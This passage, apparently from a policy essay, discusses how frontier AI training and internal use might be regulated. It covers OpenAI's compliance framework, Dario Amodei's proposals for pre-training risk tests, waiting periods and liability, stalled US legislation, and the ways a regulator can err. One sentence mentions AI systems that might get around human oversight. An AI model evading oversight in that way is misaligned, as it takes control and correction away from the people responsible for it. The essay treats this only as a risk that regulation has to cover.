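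A law applies to every developer in its territory and can give someone outside the company the power to stop a test. Existing laws seem to leave much of the problem uncovered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's AI Act. The company assesses the risks of systems it has released, but assesses internal use only where a system might get around human oversight. If the laws require no more than this, a dangerous training run could happen before most of the duties apply.

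OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for more regulation. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals on 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced system or starts to use it internally, with mandatory tests by the government or government-approved assessors. The authorities could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. He also proposes that developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable system to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days.

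Amodei would also keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had followed the safety rules. Liability is useful for incidents like those of 2026, where the victims can still sue and the company can afford to pay. It does much less to deter a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one and there might be no court left to order payment. Someone therefore has to be able to block a test that carries such a risk before it starts.

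These proposals were not law by early December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation had largely stalled, though it might move after the Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027. Critics worry that strict rules would favour established companies (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*). A national law doesn't bind foreign developers, so it only partly answers the argument from rivals.

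A regulator can also make mistakes. If it knows less than the developer, it may approve a bad test because the safety case sounds convincing, or block a good one because officials expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay. Evaluators with good access could help with the first problem by giving the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the developer. For the second, the law could require the regulator to give its reasons by a fixed date, so the developer can answer them and apply again.
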